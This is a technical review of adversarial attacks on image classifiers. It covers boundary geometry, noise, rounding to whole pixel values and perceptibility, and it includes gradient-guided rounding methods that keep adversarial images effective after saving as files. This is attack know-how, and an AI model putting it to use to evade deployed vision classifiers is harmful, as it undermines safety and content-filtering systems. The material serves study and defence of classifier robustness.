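The DeepFool image in the example is 0.08 past the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.08 restores its label 16% of the time, and noise with σ = 0.8 does so 46% of the time. The stronger noise restores the eight-step image's label only about 2% of the time, because that image is 1.6 past the boundary. The clean image is 4 from the boundary and loses its label to this noise about three times in ten million. At a flat boundary between two classes, an image's 0.7-persistence is about 1.9 times its distance to the boundary, so it is 0.15 for the DeepFool image, 3.1 for the eight-step image and 7.6 for the clean one.

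The probability that noise returns the image to its original class never exceeds one half, however strong the noise. Noise is as likely to push the image deeper into the wrong class as toward the boundary, so at best it makes the starting depth irrelevant. The limit still holds with more than two classes if the boundaries are flat, because the original class lies entirely on the far side of its boundary with the wrong class. The extra classes only add ways for the image to leave "helmet" without reaching "teapot".

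### Why random noise has to be so long

The two-input example makes noise look more effective than it is on a photograph. In a space of *n* dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√*n*, but its component along any one direction is only about σ. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, √*n* is about 388, so nearly all of the noise's length lies in directions that do not move the image towards the boundary.

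If the boundary is flat and random noise is exactly as long as a DeepFool perturbation on such a photograph, the noise's standard deviation per value is 1/388 of that length. The image's depth past the boundary is about 1/51 of the same length, or 7.6 standard deviations, so the chance of restoring the label is around one in a hundred trillion. The noise would have to be 7.6 times as long as the perturbation to succeed even 16% of the time. The thin margin that makes DeepFool images so sensitive to partial removal of the perturbation therefore does very little to make random noise effective.

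Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the corresponding result for clean images. They compare the smallest perturbation in any direction with the smallest one inside a randomly chosen subspace of *m* dimensions. With high probability, the second is longer by a factor of about

√(*n*/*m*).

With a single random direction, *m* = 1 and the factor is √*n*. An attacker who can search a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum, which may still be imperceptible.

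This holds for linear classifiers without further conditions. For other classifiers, the proof requires the boundary between each relevant pair of classes to be nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues consider the largest balls that fit on either side of the boundary while touching it, and define curvature as one over the smallest of their radii. The curvature times the distance from the image to the boundary must not exceed 0.2*m*/*n*, divided by a constant that is close to one for large *m* and larger for a single direction. For one random direction through a photograph of 150,528 values (*m* = 1, *n* = 150,528), the smallest radius would have to be at least 750,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

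They measured the factor only for subspaces containing between a quarter and a hundredth of all dimensions. On four networks, with 1,000 images each, it was on average within 10% of the prediction, which confirms factors between 2 and 10. They also showed one ImageNet example of purely random noise, where the expected factor was about 400 and the noise was plainly visible. They judged the curvature condition plausible for subspaces of about a thousandth of the dimensions, based on two-dimensional slices of the boundary. The exact factor for a single random direction in a deep network is therefore less certain than the general claim that random noise is inefficient.

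Other measurements support the general claim. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues, 2023) compared DeepFool's perturbations with 16,500 random ones of the same lengths. For AlexNet, the relative change in output divided by the relative change in input averaged about 102 with DeepFool and less than 2 with random directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the distance to the boundary was smallest in adversarial directions, larger in directions towards other classes, and largest in random directions.

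Noise is an inefficient way to change a classifier's label, but a classifier's errors under noise are related to its adversarial errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the two are forms of the same phenomenon. If noise changes a clean image's label 1% of the time, the flat-boundary formula puts the boundary 2.33σ from the image. On the photograph, the noise is 388σ long, so a perturbation 167 times shorter can reach the same boundary.

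The same contrast between chosen and random changes applies after an attack. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves, for its theoretical setting, that a small, suitably chosen change can make an adversarial image harmless, while random noise is very unlikely to restore the correct label. Preprocessing usually falls between the two. The error from JPEG compression isn't in a random direction, because it depends on the image and the perturbation, but it isn't chosen to point back across the boundary either.

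### Curved boundaries

In some experiments, noise restores the label more than half the time, which flat boundaries cannot explain. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) took a handwritten 0 from the MNIST digit dataset and used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make nine altered versions, one for each wrong digit. They then drew 10,000 random points from a small cube around each altered image, and the network classified a majority of the points as 0. The limit of one half for flat boundaries applies here too, because uniform noise in a cube is as symmetric as Gaussian noise.

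One defence exploits this fragility by classifying random points around each input and taking the majority label. It reduced the success rate of targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks from 100% to below 20% on MNIST and below 7% on CIFAR-10. An attack counted as failed if the image no longer received the attacker's chosen label, even if its new label was also wrong.

Even slight curvature in the boundary can remove the limit. Suppose the wrong class fills a ball of radius 100 in a space of *n* = 150,528 dimensions, with the original class all around it, and an attacked image lies 0.08 inside the surface. Add random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.02 in each dimension. The noise is almost entirely perpendicular to the line from the image to the centre, so by Pythagoras' theorem it increases the squared distance from the centre by about *n*σ², from 9,984 to about 10,044. The squared distance to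 the surface is 10,000, so the image leaves the ball almost every time. At a flat boundary, the same noise would restore the label about three times in 100,000.

The surface of that ball would look flat near the image, since it falls away by only 0.08 at four units to the side. But noise acts in all 150,528 directions at once, and the tiny bends in each direction add up. This may be why two-dimensional slices of real boundaries look nearly straight while noise behaves as if the boundaries were curved.

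Depth still matters inside the ball, though less than at a flat boundary. Noise pushes the image out of the ball once *n*σ² exceeds about 2*Rd*, where *R* is the ball's radius. An image 20 times as deep therefore needs noise about 4.5 times as strong, whereas at a flat boundary it would need noise 20 times as strong for the same chance of crossing.

For a general smooth boundary, the average effect of weak noise depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Noise tends to move an attacked image out of the wrong class's region if that region bulges towards the original image overall, and deeper in if the original class's region bulges into the wrong one.

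Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured these curvatures for 50 correctly classified test images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026). They found that the boundary bends in both directions at every boundary point, so a ball is a simplification. In networks with ordinary training, the mean curvature near natural images tended to be negative. In their convention, this means that the boundary bends away from the original image, so on balance the wrong class bulges towards the image, as the ball does. They also found that the boundary stays close to the image across large subspaces, which counts against the idea that adversarial images occupy isolated points or sharp spikes.

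Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, made the boundaries much flatter. If noise restores labels because the boundaries are curved, it should work less well on these networks for images pushed the same distance past the boundary.

Bell and colleagues found an asymmetry that supports this. They measured persistence along a straight line from a photograph of a goldfinch to a copy that I-FGSM had altered to be classified as an indigo bunting, another bird. Persistence dropped abruptly at the boundary, whereas a flat boundary would give equal persistence at equal distances on either side. Averaged over many goldfinch attacks, natural images were about three times as persistent as attacked ones on AlexNet and 13 times as persistent on VGG-16, a deeper network. Most of these were fixed-step attacks, so low persistence isn't confined to minimal attacks.

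The pattern reversed on very simple networks. With a single layer trained on MNIST, attacked images had an average persistence between 1.7 and 12.2, compared with 0.9 to 1.9 for natural ones. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the large perturbations needed to fool such networks. The attacked images probably also ended well past the boundary, because a large perturbation does not by itself create persistence when the boundary is nearly flat.

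Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, compared a linear classifier with deep networks more directly. They searched for small perturbations, then added increasingly strong noise to 125 attacked images per classifier. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the perturbations to move all the images out of the wrong class. On MNIST, weak noise returned more images to the correct class for the linear classifier than for the convolutional network. Under strong noise, more of the linear classifier's images stayed adversarial, a plateau that the flat-boundary formula predicts. On ImageNet, noise as strong as the perturbation usually changed the classification of either all 100 noisy copies of an image or none of them. This resembles the sharp threshold of the ball more than the gradual rise at a flat boundary.

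Distance to the boundary cannot fully explain this fragility. Roth and colleagues used DeepFool to measure the distance from images to their nearest boundary, which averaged 0.37 for PGD images and 0.27 for the originals. The PGD images were farther away, yet noise still pulled their scores towards the original class. The researchers describe the attacked image as sitting in a cone that the original class surrounds. In the thesis *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019), Moosavi-Dezfooli also used a property of boundary curvature to detect small perturbations and recover labels.

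In the PGD tests, however, adding noise did not generally restore the original label. As the noise increased, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other class, but it never became the highest. Cao and Gong's Carlini-Wagner images did return to their original class. A likely reason for the difference is that Carlini-Wagner images start close to a curved boundary while PGD images start well past it, but the two studies also used different networks and noise.

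### Depth or frequency

A rival explanation is that fragility depends less on how far the image is past the boundary and more on the perturbation's frequency content, or how finely it varies from pixel to pixel. On this account, JPEG compression and blurring remove fine speckle but not broad, smooth changes, wherever the image lies relative to the boundary.

The two explanations are compatible because depth largely sets the share of the perturbation that must be removed to repair the image, while frequency influences the share that preprocessing removes. In the linear example, a filter that removed 60% of each perturbation's effect on *f* would repair both the DeepFool image and the eight-step image, one that removed 10% would repair only the DeepFool image, and one that removed 1% would repair neither. Depth therefore makes a difference only when the share removed falls between the shares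 needed to repair the two images, and a strong filter could make depth look unimportant.

Comparing DeepFool with I-FGSM cannot show whether depth or frequency matters more, because the attacks differ in direction as well as depth. A better experiment would lengthen a single perturbation in stages, which increases its depth without changing its mix of frequencies. It would also compare fine and smooth perturbations at the same depth, and pass all the images through the same filters. If depth matters more, the destruction rate should fall sharply as a perturbation gets longer and differ little between fine and smooth ones. If frequency matters more, the rate should fall only slightly with length but differ greatly between fine and smooth perturbations.

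Cao and Gong ran something close to the lengthening half of this experiment. When they doubled the perturbations to move images further past the boundary, the most successful attack got past their vote on MNIST 64% of the time, compared with under 20% for the original targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks. This suggests that distance past the boundary matters even when the mix of frequencies stays the same. However, their defence samples random noise and does not filter out fine detail, so the result may not carry over to JPEG compression or blurring.

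## Rounding to whole pixel values

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number, so saving an attacked image rounds off any fractions. Rounding is about the mildest form of preprocessing, since it changes no value by more than half a grey level, which nobody could see. Yet it can undo most of the perturbations that some popular attacks produce. Carlini and Wagner discussed the effect under the heading "discretization", and later papers call it the discretisation problem.

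The two-input classifier *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5 shows how rounding can undo a perturbation, if its inputs are in grey levels. DeepFool moved the image from (3, 4) to (0.552, 0.736), where *f* = −0.4 and the label is "helmet". Rounding moves that point to (1, 1), where *f* = 2 and the label is "teapot" again. Six sign steps of 0.5 ended at (0, 1), which rounding doesn't change because both values are already whole numbers.

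### Why attacks produce fractions

Most networks take rescaled pixel values as input. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes values from −0.5 to 0.5 in one software package and from −1 to 1 in another (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019, *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*). Each value in a rescaled photograph still has only 256 possible levels, but a gradient attack treats the scale as continuous and can produce values between those levels. Of the 35 attack and verification methods that Bu and colleagues analysed, only BIM, also known as I-FGSM, works in whole grey levels by design.

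In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from major 2019 computer vision conferences. In 88% of the papers, the attacks produced arrays of real numbers that were not valid images. The organisers of a 2017 attack and defence competition had openly allowed this, letting attackers choose the exact floating-point numbers the network would read.

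Bonnet and colleagues think this misunderstands the threat. An attacker can feed anything to a private copy of the network, but the aim is to fool somebody else's copy, which usually means uploading a file. Cropping and resizing produce fractions, but they happen inside the classifier, where the attacker has no access. The file format seldom allows fractions either. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DMS* that JPEG, PNG and BMP files all store integers. TIFF and OpenEXR files can store fractions, but researchers in this field rarely use them.

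Bonnet and colleagues add that checking for non-integer pixel values would be the simplest defence and would block most published attacks. The check would have to run before any resizing, and an attacker whose perturbation survives rounding could pass it by saving the image as an ordinary PNG. Their point is therefore more useful as a criticism of how researchers test defences, since many papers measure clean accuracy on real images but robustness on arrays with non-integer values, which cameras and image files don't normally produce.

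### When a small change vanishes

The original image's pixel values are whole numbers, so rounding the attacked image is the same as rounding the perturbation and adding the result to the original. A change of 0.4 grey levels becomes 0, while a change of 0.6 becomes 1. FGSM changes nearly every value by ε, so rounding removes the whole perturbation if ε is below half a level, and enlarges every change to a full level if ε is between a half and one.

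Other attacks change some values more than others. To study them, Bonnet and colleagues modelled the perturbation as a vector in a random direction, for a colour image with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. When the changes are large, the rounding error behaves like independent noise and adds 1/12 to the mean squared change, but when they are small, most of them round to zero. Rounding shrinks the perturbation if the mean squared change is below about 0.08, equivalent to a root-mean-square (RMS) change of 0.28 grey levels, and enlarges it above that.

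The label depends on how the perturbation changes the scores, though, and only indirectly on its length. Suppose the classifier is linear and the perturbation lies along its gradient, as DeepFool's does. If the individual changes follow a bell curve, as they nearly do in the random-direction model, we can calculate how much of the attack's effect rounding undoes.

| RMS change before rounding (grey levels) | RMS change after rounding | Share of the effect on *f* undone |
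|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | almost 0 | almost all |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 82% |
| 0.28 | 0.27 | 42% |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 8.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.4% |

At an RMS change of 0.28 grey levels, rounding hardly alters the perturbation's length but removes two-fifths of its effect, because it sets many small useful changes to zero and enlarges a few larger ones. A DeepFool image with the usual 2% overshoot can lose only 2.0% of its effect and still be misclassified, so under these assumptions its RMS change would have to be at least 0.48 grey levels.

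### Measured losses

Bu and colleagues ran 20 publicly available attack tools, mostly with default settings, and counted successful attacks before and after converting the pixel values to whole numbers. Their ImageNet tests used 100 photographs that four standard networks had all classified correctly, one from each of 100 randomly chosen classes. Fourteen of the 20 tools lost some of their successes after conversion, and eight lost more than half.

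| Attack | Network | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Inception-v3 | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | Inception-v3 | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | Inception-v3 | 100% | 53% |
| Boundary Attack | VGG19 | 100% | 28% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% |
| Bandits | Inception-v3 | 94% | 11% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | Inception-v3 | 100% | 10% |

L-BFGS is the early minimal attack of Szegedy and colleagues. NES-PGD and Bandits are fixed-budget attacks that estimate the gradient by querying the classifier repeatedly.

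The ranking in this table is weak evidence about the attacks. The tools were used on different networks, and some had to produce a chosen class while others, including DeepFool, needed only a wrong label. Bu and colleagues warn that comparing the tools may be unfair. BIM scored perfectly because its steps were whole numbers of grey levels, so its images contained no fractions to round.

Foolbox, a library of attacks, by default follows BIM with a binary search along the line between the clean image and the attacked one for the point where the label changes. In a further test, Bu and colleagues left this search on and kept BIM's other settings the same. The share of BIM's successes lost to rounding rose from 0% to 90%. The search had left the attacked images close to the boundary where the label changes.

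This is nearly a controlled experiment, with two flaws. The code came from a different library, and the binary search both reduces the depth past the boundary and replaces whole-number changes with fractions. We can't tell from this test how much of the loss came from each of these effects.

Zhu and colleagues attacked three networks with images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes. Their fixed-step attacks, I-FGSM and PGD, also produced fractional pixel values, since the step size of 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On Inception-v3, 97% of I-FGSM attacks and 98% of PGD attacks succeeded after rounding, compared with 24% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. On the other two networks, about 73% of Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded, and both fixed-step attacks stayed above 97%. Fractional values alone evidently don't ruin an attack. But the budget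 was 0.3, or about 76 grey levels, and rounding was very unlikely to undo perturbations that large.

The rounding rule made a surprising difference. Carlini-Wagner attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded 89% of the time when Zhu and colleagues always rounded down, and 88% when they always rounded up. A likely reason is that rounding down removes only half of the perturbation. It deletes a change of +0.2 but enlarges a change of −0.2 to −1, a full grey level in the direction the attacker wanted. Rounding to the nearest integer deletes both changes.

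Rounding can also undo the counterexamples found by tools meant to prove a classifier robust. One such tool, MIPVerify, found counterexamples for 42 of 100 handwritten digits, but the classifier labelled all of these counterexamples correctly after rounding. A classifier can therefore fail verification because of inputs that no ordinary image file can contain.

### Rounding in the attacker's favour

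An attacker who knows the image must be a valid file can choose which way to round each value. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2016. They rounded to the nearest integer and, if the attack had weakened, changed one pixel value at a time by greedy search until it worked again. They report that this search never failed, and their published success rates include the rounding. They wrote that rounding would only "slightly degrade" the adversarial image, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 100% to 10% on ImageNet.

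The greedy search explains part of the discrepancy. Bu and colleagues obtained a version of the code that included it, but only for handwritten digits. With the default settings, 22.9% of attacks still worked after ordinary rounding, compared with 99.7% when the greedy search was added, at almost the same distortion. Without this last stage, the attack would produce much more fragile images than those Carlini and Wagner reported on.

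Bonnet and colleagues developed a faster method that works after any gradient-based attack. Each fractional value can go up or down to the nearest integer. The method first rounds every value towards the original image, which gives the smallest perturbation, but the result usually no longer fools the classifier. It then uses one gradient to rank the values by how much rounding each the other way would increase the perturbation's squared length, relative to how much it would help fool the classifier. A binary search finds how many of the best-ranked values to round the other way. In their ImageNet tests, this took at most 18 further runs of the network per image.

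In the two-input example, rounding (0.552, 0.736) towards the original gives (1, 1), the failed image. Lowering the first value to 0 adds 5 to the perturbation's squared length and reduces *f* by 3, a ratio of 1.67. Lowering the second to 0 adds 7 and reduces *f* by 4, a ratio of 1.75. The method lowers the first value because its ratio is smaller, and stops at (0, 1), where *f* = −1. The perturbation's length is 4.24, compared with 4.08 for DeepFool's fractional version.

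The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM, the L2 version of PGD, and Carlini-Wagner. The fixed-step attacks were run with many settings, and the smallest successful perturbation was kept for each image. Ordinary rounding ruined all four attacks on ResNet-18, while gradient-guided rounding restored nearly all their success at a given distortion. It also improved FGSM, whose success rate at an RMS change of 0.4 was ten percentage points higher than without rounding. The differences between the four attacks became tiny.

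Guided rounding adds only a small distortion in grey levels, though the proportional increase over ordinary rounding is not always small. Bonnet and colleagues show four of their worst cases, photographs that PGD altered to fool ResNet-50. The RMS changes were between 0.23 and 0.33 grey levels after ordinary rounding, and the network gave all four images their original labels again. Guided rounding increased the changes to between 0.32 and 0.51 grey levels, and all four images fooled the network.

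Adversarial training increased the size of the perturbation needed for an attack far more than rounding did. Attacking an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with the same four photographs required RMS changes of 6.9 to 11.8 grey levels, around 20 times as much as for the ordinary version, and the perturbations were visible. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate on clean images, classifying only 69% correctly, compared with 93% for the ordinary version.

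Other attacks handle whole pixel values during the search. DDN can round after every step, so later steps can correct the rounding error. When Bonnet and colleagues limited each attack to 100 gradient computations, this version of DDN did worse than Carlini-Wagner and PGD with guided rounding at the end. DDN improved when they put guided rounding inside its loop. Bu and colleagues built an attack that searches only whole-number perturbations. It samples changes of up to ten grey levels, gets the classifier's probabilities for each, and narrows the search around the most promising samples. Without gradients, it fooled Inception-v3 on 99 of the 100 photographs, or 96 when it had to produce a chosen class.

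Restricting an existing attack to whole pixel values can make it need many more queries. Bu and colleagues made NES-PGD move by exactly one grey level at a time, within a perturbation budget of ten. Rounding then barely changed its success rate, which was 74% before and 73% after, but the average number of queries rose from about 12,500 to 215,000.

More recent work treats valid image files as an achievable requirement. *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2022) extended guided rounding to JPEG files, which store rounded frequency coefficients instead of pixel values, and reported no extra distortion. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack on models that read images and text, with a budget of eight grey levels and every result saved in 8-bit form. Of 120,000 saved results, 7,042 (about 6%) were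 identical to the clean image because the optimised changes had rounded away, even though the budget was 16 times the half-level threshold.

### Attack family or stopping rule

Whether an attack is minimal-perturbation or fixed-step poorly predicts how much success it loses to rounding. I-FGSM and PGD failed after rounding when Bonnet and colleagues tuned them for the least distortion, and BIM failed when a binary search took it back to the decision boundary. Carlini-Wagner survived rounding when Bu and colleagues made it continue past the boundary. Raising κ from 0 to 15 increased its success after rounding from 10% to 99%.

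Most of the fragile attacks use a rule that stops them close to the decision boundary. Rounding can undo these attacks because the changes may be small enough to vanish and because the image is only slightly past the boundary. On ordinary networks, the two weaknesses usually occur together. If the errors that Bu and colleagues report are on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the RMS change for Carlini-Wagner was about 0.31 grey levels with κ = 0 and 0.62 with κ = 15. The larger κ therefore moved the image further past the boundary and also raised many of its changes above half a grey level.

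Results from the adversarially trained network help to separate the two explanations. Rounding returned three of the four PGD images on that network to their original labels, although the RMS changes were between 7 and 12 grey levels and the rounding error was only about 0.3. Rounding can have removed very little of the perturbation, so the images must have been sensitive to slight disturbances, as one would expect just past the decision boundary. Four selected photographs are weak evidence, but NES-PGD and Bandits fit the same pattern. On the same assumption about scale, their RMS changes were roughly 8 and 12 grey levels, yet rounding still reversed 47% and 88% of their successes. Both attacks aim to use few queries, so they have a reason to stop at the first success.

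The stopping rule explains DeepFool's losses less convincingly than those of BIM or Carlini-Wagner. Bu and colleagues raised DeepFool's overshoot from 0.02 to 0.5 and then to 1, which should have put the images much further past the boundary, but success after rounding was 23%, 23% and 24% respectively. The mean squared change grew by a factor of 2.7, rather than the 3.8 expected if the underlying perturbation had stayed the same. The larger overshoot may have let the search stop earlier, leaving the images closer to the boundary than the setting suggests. Even so, the linear picture predicts a clear improvement, and there is no measurement of how far past the boundary the images were.

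## Whether people can see the perturbation

The perturbations from minimal-perturbation attacks are said to be harder to see than those from fixed-step attacks, and they are often much smaller. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured perturbation size by dividing the L2 norm of each perturbation by that of the image and averaging over the test images.

| Network (dataset) | DeepFool | FGSM | Ratio |
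|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5 |
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5 |

For a photograph with an RMS pixel value of 128, the GoogLeNet figures correspond to RMS changes of about six grey levels for FGSM and a quarter of a grey level for DeepFool, which is small enough for rounding to erase.

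This comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM takes only one step and, as noted earlier, was run with a single ε large enough for the harder images. The table also reports L2 size, while FGSM limits L-infinity size. On four smaller networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the L-infinity version of DeepFool produced perturbations only 1.9 to 3 times smaller than FGSM's when measured in L-infinity. On the same networks, DeepFool's perturbations were 3.5 to 5.2 times smaller in L2.

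### The gap to I-FGSM and PGD

In *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues tested iterative attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran each fixed-budget attack at several budgets and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The averages below are L2 norms of the successful perturbations, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Every attack succeeded on at least 92% of the images.

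| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNetV2-50 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.92 | 8.20 |
| I-FGSM | 5.54 | 7.58 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 4.91 | 9.84 |
| PGD, L2 version | 1.80 | 3.63 |

PGD, a fixed-step attack, produced the smallest perturbations. On Inception-v3, its average perturbation was equivalent to an RMS change of about 0.9 grey levels, compared with 2.4 for Carlini-Wagner and 2.7 for I-FGSM.

The Carlini-Wagner attack can probably do better than it did here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its optimiser, Adam, handles the penalty on perturbation size badly. Bu and colleagues' tests of the same attack on Inception-v3 suggested an RMS change of only about 0.3 grey levels. Still, the table shows that PGD can produce small perturbations when someone searches for the smallest budget that works.

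Most users of PGD don't search for the smallest budget that works. They set a fixed one, such as eight grey levels, which allows an RMS change of up to eight, about nine times the PGD average above. The reputation of minimal attacks therefore roughly fits how people usually run the two kinds of attack, at least against ordinary networks, but it is a less reliable guide to what the attacks can do.

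### Equal norms, unequal visibility

A norm adds up changes regardless of where they fall. Random speckle with a standard deviation of eight grey levels has an L2 norm of about 800 in any greyscale patch of 100 by 100 pixels. In a patch of clear sky it looks like grain, but in a patch of gravel, where neighbouring pixels already differ by much more, it is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues point out that digital watermarking relies on the same effect, since textured areas and contours can hide a strong signal that would be visible in flat areas.

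Spatial frequency and colour affect how visible a perturbation is, too. Brightening the whole patch of sky by eight grey levels also gives an L2 norm of 800, but someone who hadn't seen the original would see only a slightly brighter sky. People resolve fine variation in brightness better than in colour, so speckle that alternates between two equally bright colours tends to be less conspicuous than light and dark speckle.

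The structural similarity index, SSIM, tries to account for some of this. It compares two images patch by patch on brightness, contrast and structure, and gives a score of at most 1, for identical images. If the average brightness of a patch stays the same, the score is

SSIM = (2σₓᵧ + *C*) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + *C*),

where σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations of the original and altered patches, σₓᵧ is their covariance, and *C* is a small constant, usually (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5. Suppose the sky has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels and the gravel 40. The speckle is unrelated to the picture, so it adds 64 to the variance of the altered patch and leaves the covariance equal to the original variance. The sky then scores 66.5/130.5 = 0.51 and the gravel 3,258.5/3,322.5 = 0.98, for perturbations of the same L2 norm.

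Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether perturbations of equal L2 norm affect people's recognition of images equally. They made two attacked versions of each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, both exactly 6 from the original in L2 norm on the 0-to-1 scale. One version started from an image with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original and the other from an image with low SSIM. Separate groups of online participants, 99 people in all, chose one of ten labels for each image. They were right 93% of the time on clean images, 89% on the high-SSIM versions and 57% on the low-SSIM ones.

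These perturbations were large. An L2 norm of 6 on such a small image is an RMS change of about 28 grey levels, and the classifier was adversarially trained, which makes it hard to fool with smaller ones. Participants had to name the object, which many people could do while plainly seeing that something was wrong with the picture. The experiment shows that L2 norm alone doesn't determine how badly a perturbation damages an image for a human viewer, but it doesn't give a threshold for noticing one.

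A perturbation with a large norm can also change an image's appearance only slightly. Sharif and colleagues cite slightly shifted and rotated images that looked much like the originals, but their L2 distances from the originals were at least 15.8, more than twice the distance in the experiment.

### What SSIM and LPIPS miss

SSIM also handles such shifts badly. One of the rotated pictures, a horse, scored only 0.36. SSIM can also be high when the change is obvious. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph and got an SSIM of 0.95. Adding uniform noise to the original gave a lower score, 0.87, although the person in the picture stayed the same.

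Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures the distance between two images, so lower values mean the images are more similar. It passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, describes LPIPS as closer to human vision than traditional metrics. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS distances computed with the network AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how perceptible people found the changes, across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each.

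But LPIPS depends on a neural network, which an attacker can also fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often reverse how such a metric ranks images by similarity, while people's judgments stay the same. An attack that minimises LPIPS might therefore find images that get a good score but are visibly altered.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm fit human perception, and neither did SSIM or distances inside a deep network. It also surveyed 32 other papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, half of them because earlier papers had.

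### Ratings in a laboratory

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) ran the most carefully controlled viewing test that includes both families of attack. They made 360 images by attacking 12 ImageNet photographs with six methods at five settings each. The methods were FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM (another fixed-step method), DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

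Eighteen people with no special training viewed the image pairs one at a time in a room with grey walls and controlled lighting, sitting about seven times the picture height from a 27-inch monitor. The original was always on the left and the attacked copy on the right, and the viewers knew this. They rated each copy from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible".

The ratings spread fairly evenly over the scale, apart from an excess between 4.5 and 5. Fezza and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to DeepFool, which they say "often provides undetectable perturbations". This is the best direct evidence for DeepFool's reputation, especially since they used overshoots from 0.25 to 500, and even the lowest was more than twelve times the usual 0.02. Perturbations should also be easier to find with the original beside the copy than with the copy alone.

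The study can't be used to rank the two families, though. Fezza and colleagues chose the settings to produce damage ranging from invisible to severe, so an average rating for each attack would mostly reflect those choices, and they don't report one. They made their Carlini-Wagner images with κ between 10 and 70, well above 0, the value that gives the smallest perturbations.

They compared the ratings with 18 measures of image difference. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean a measure ranked the images in the same order as the viewers.

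| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD, a model of how people notice distortions | 0.973 |
| L2 norm | 0.958 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible perturbations are. Their results support this for L-infinity but hardly for L2, which ordered the images better than SSIM did. L2 tied with PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) because PSNR is a logarithm of the mean squared error, so the two always give the same order for images of the same size.

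The correlations are high partly because the perturbations range from faint to severe, and almost any sensible measure can distinguish those extremes. It is harder to predict which of two faint perturbations a person will notice, and this may be why the studies of SSIM and LPIPS disagree.

L-infinity did poorly, probably because it measures only the largest change. A sign-based attack can change nearly every pixel value by eight grey levels, while a DeepFool perturbation might change one value by eight and most others by less than one. Both have an L-infinity norm of 8. This is a problem for the literature on fixed-step attacks, which mostly reports their size in this norm.

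### How often people notice a given budget

Several recent studies measure visibility at fixed L-infinity budgets. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, report that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations tested and noticed larger ones with some consistency.

In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to pick out the altered image in pairs of original and altered face photographs, with 30 pairs at each budget. They did no better than chance at a budget of four grey levels and were right 60.8% of the time at eight. Results varied widely, so some volunteers may have done much better than that average, or some altered images may have been much easier to spot.

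With a budget of 16 grey levels, visibility depends heavily on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks at this budget on models that read both images and text. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack.

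These percentages are not detection rates, because the researchers told participants that half of the 40 images were clean when all of them were perturbed. Anyone who picks 20 of the 40 will average 50% across the four attacks, however visible the perturbations are. The percentages do show that some perturbations are much more conspicuous than others with the same L-infinity limit.

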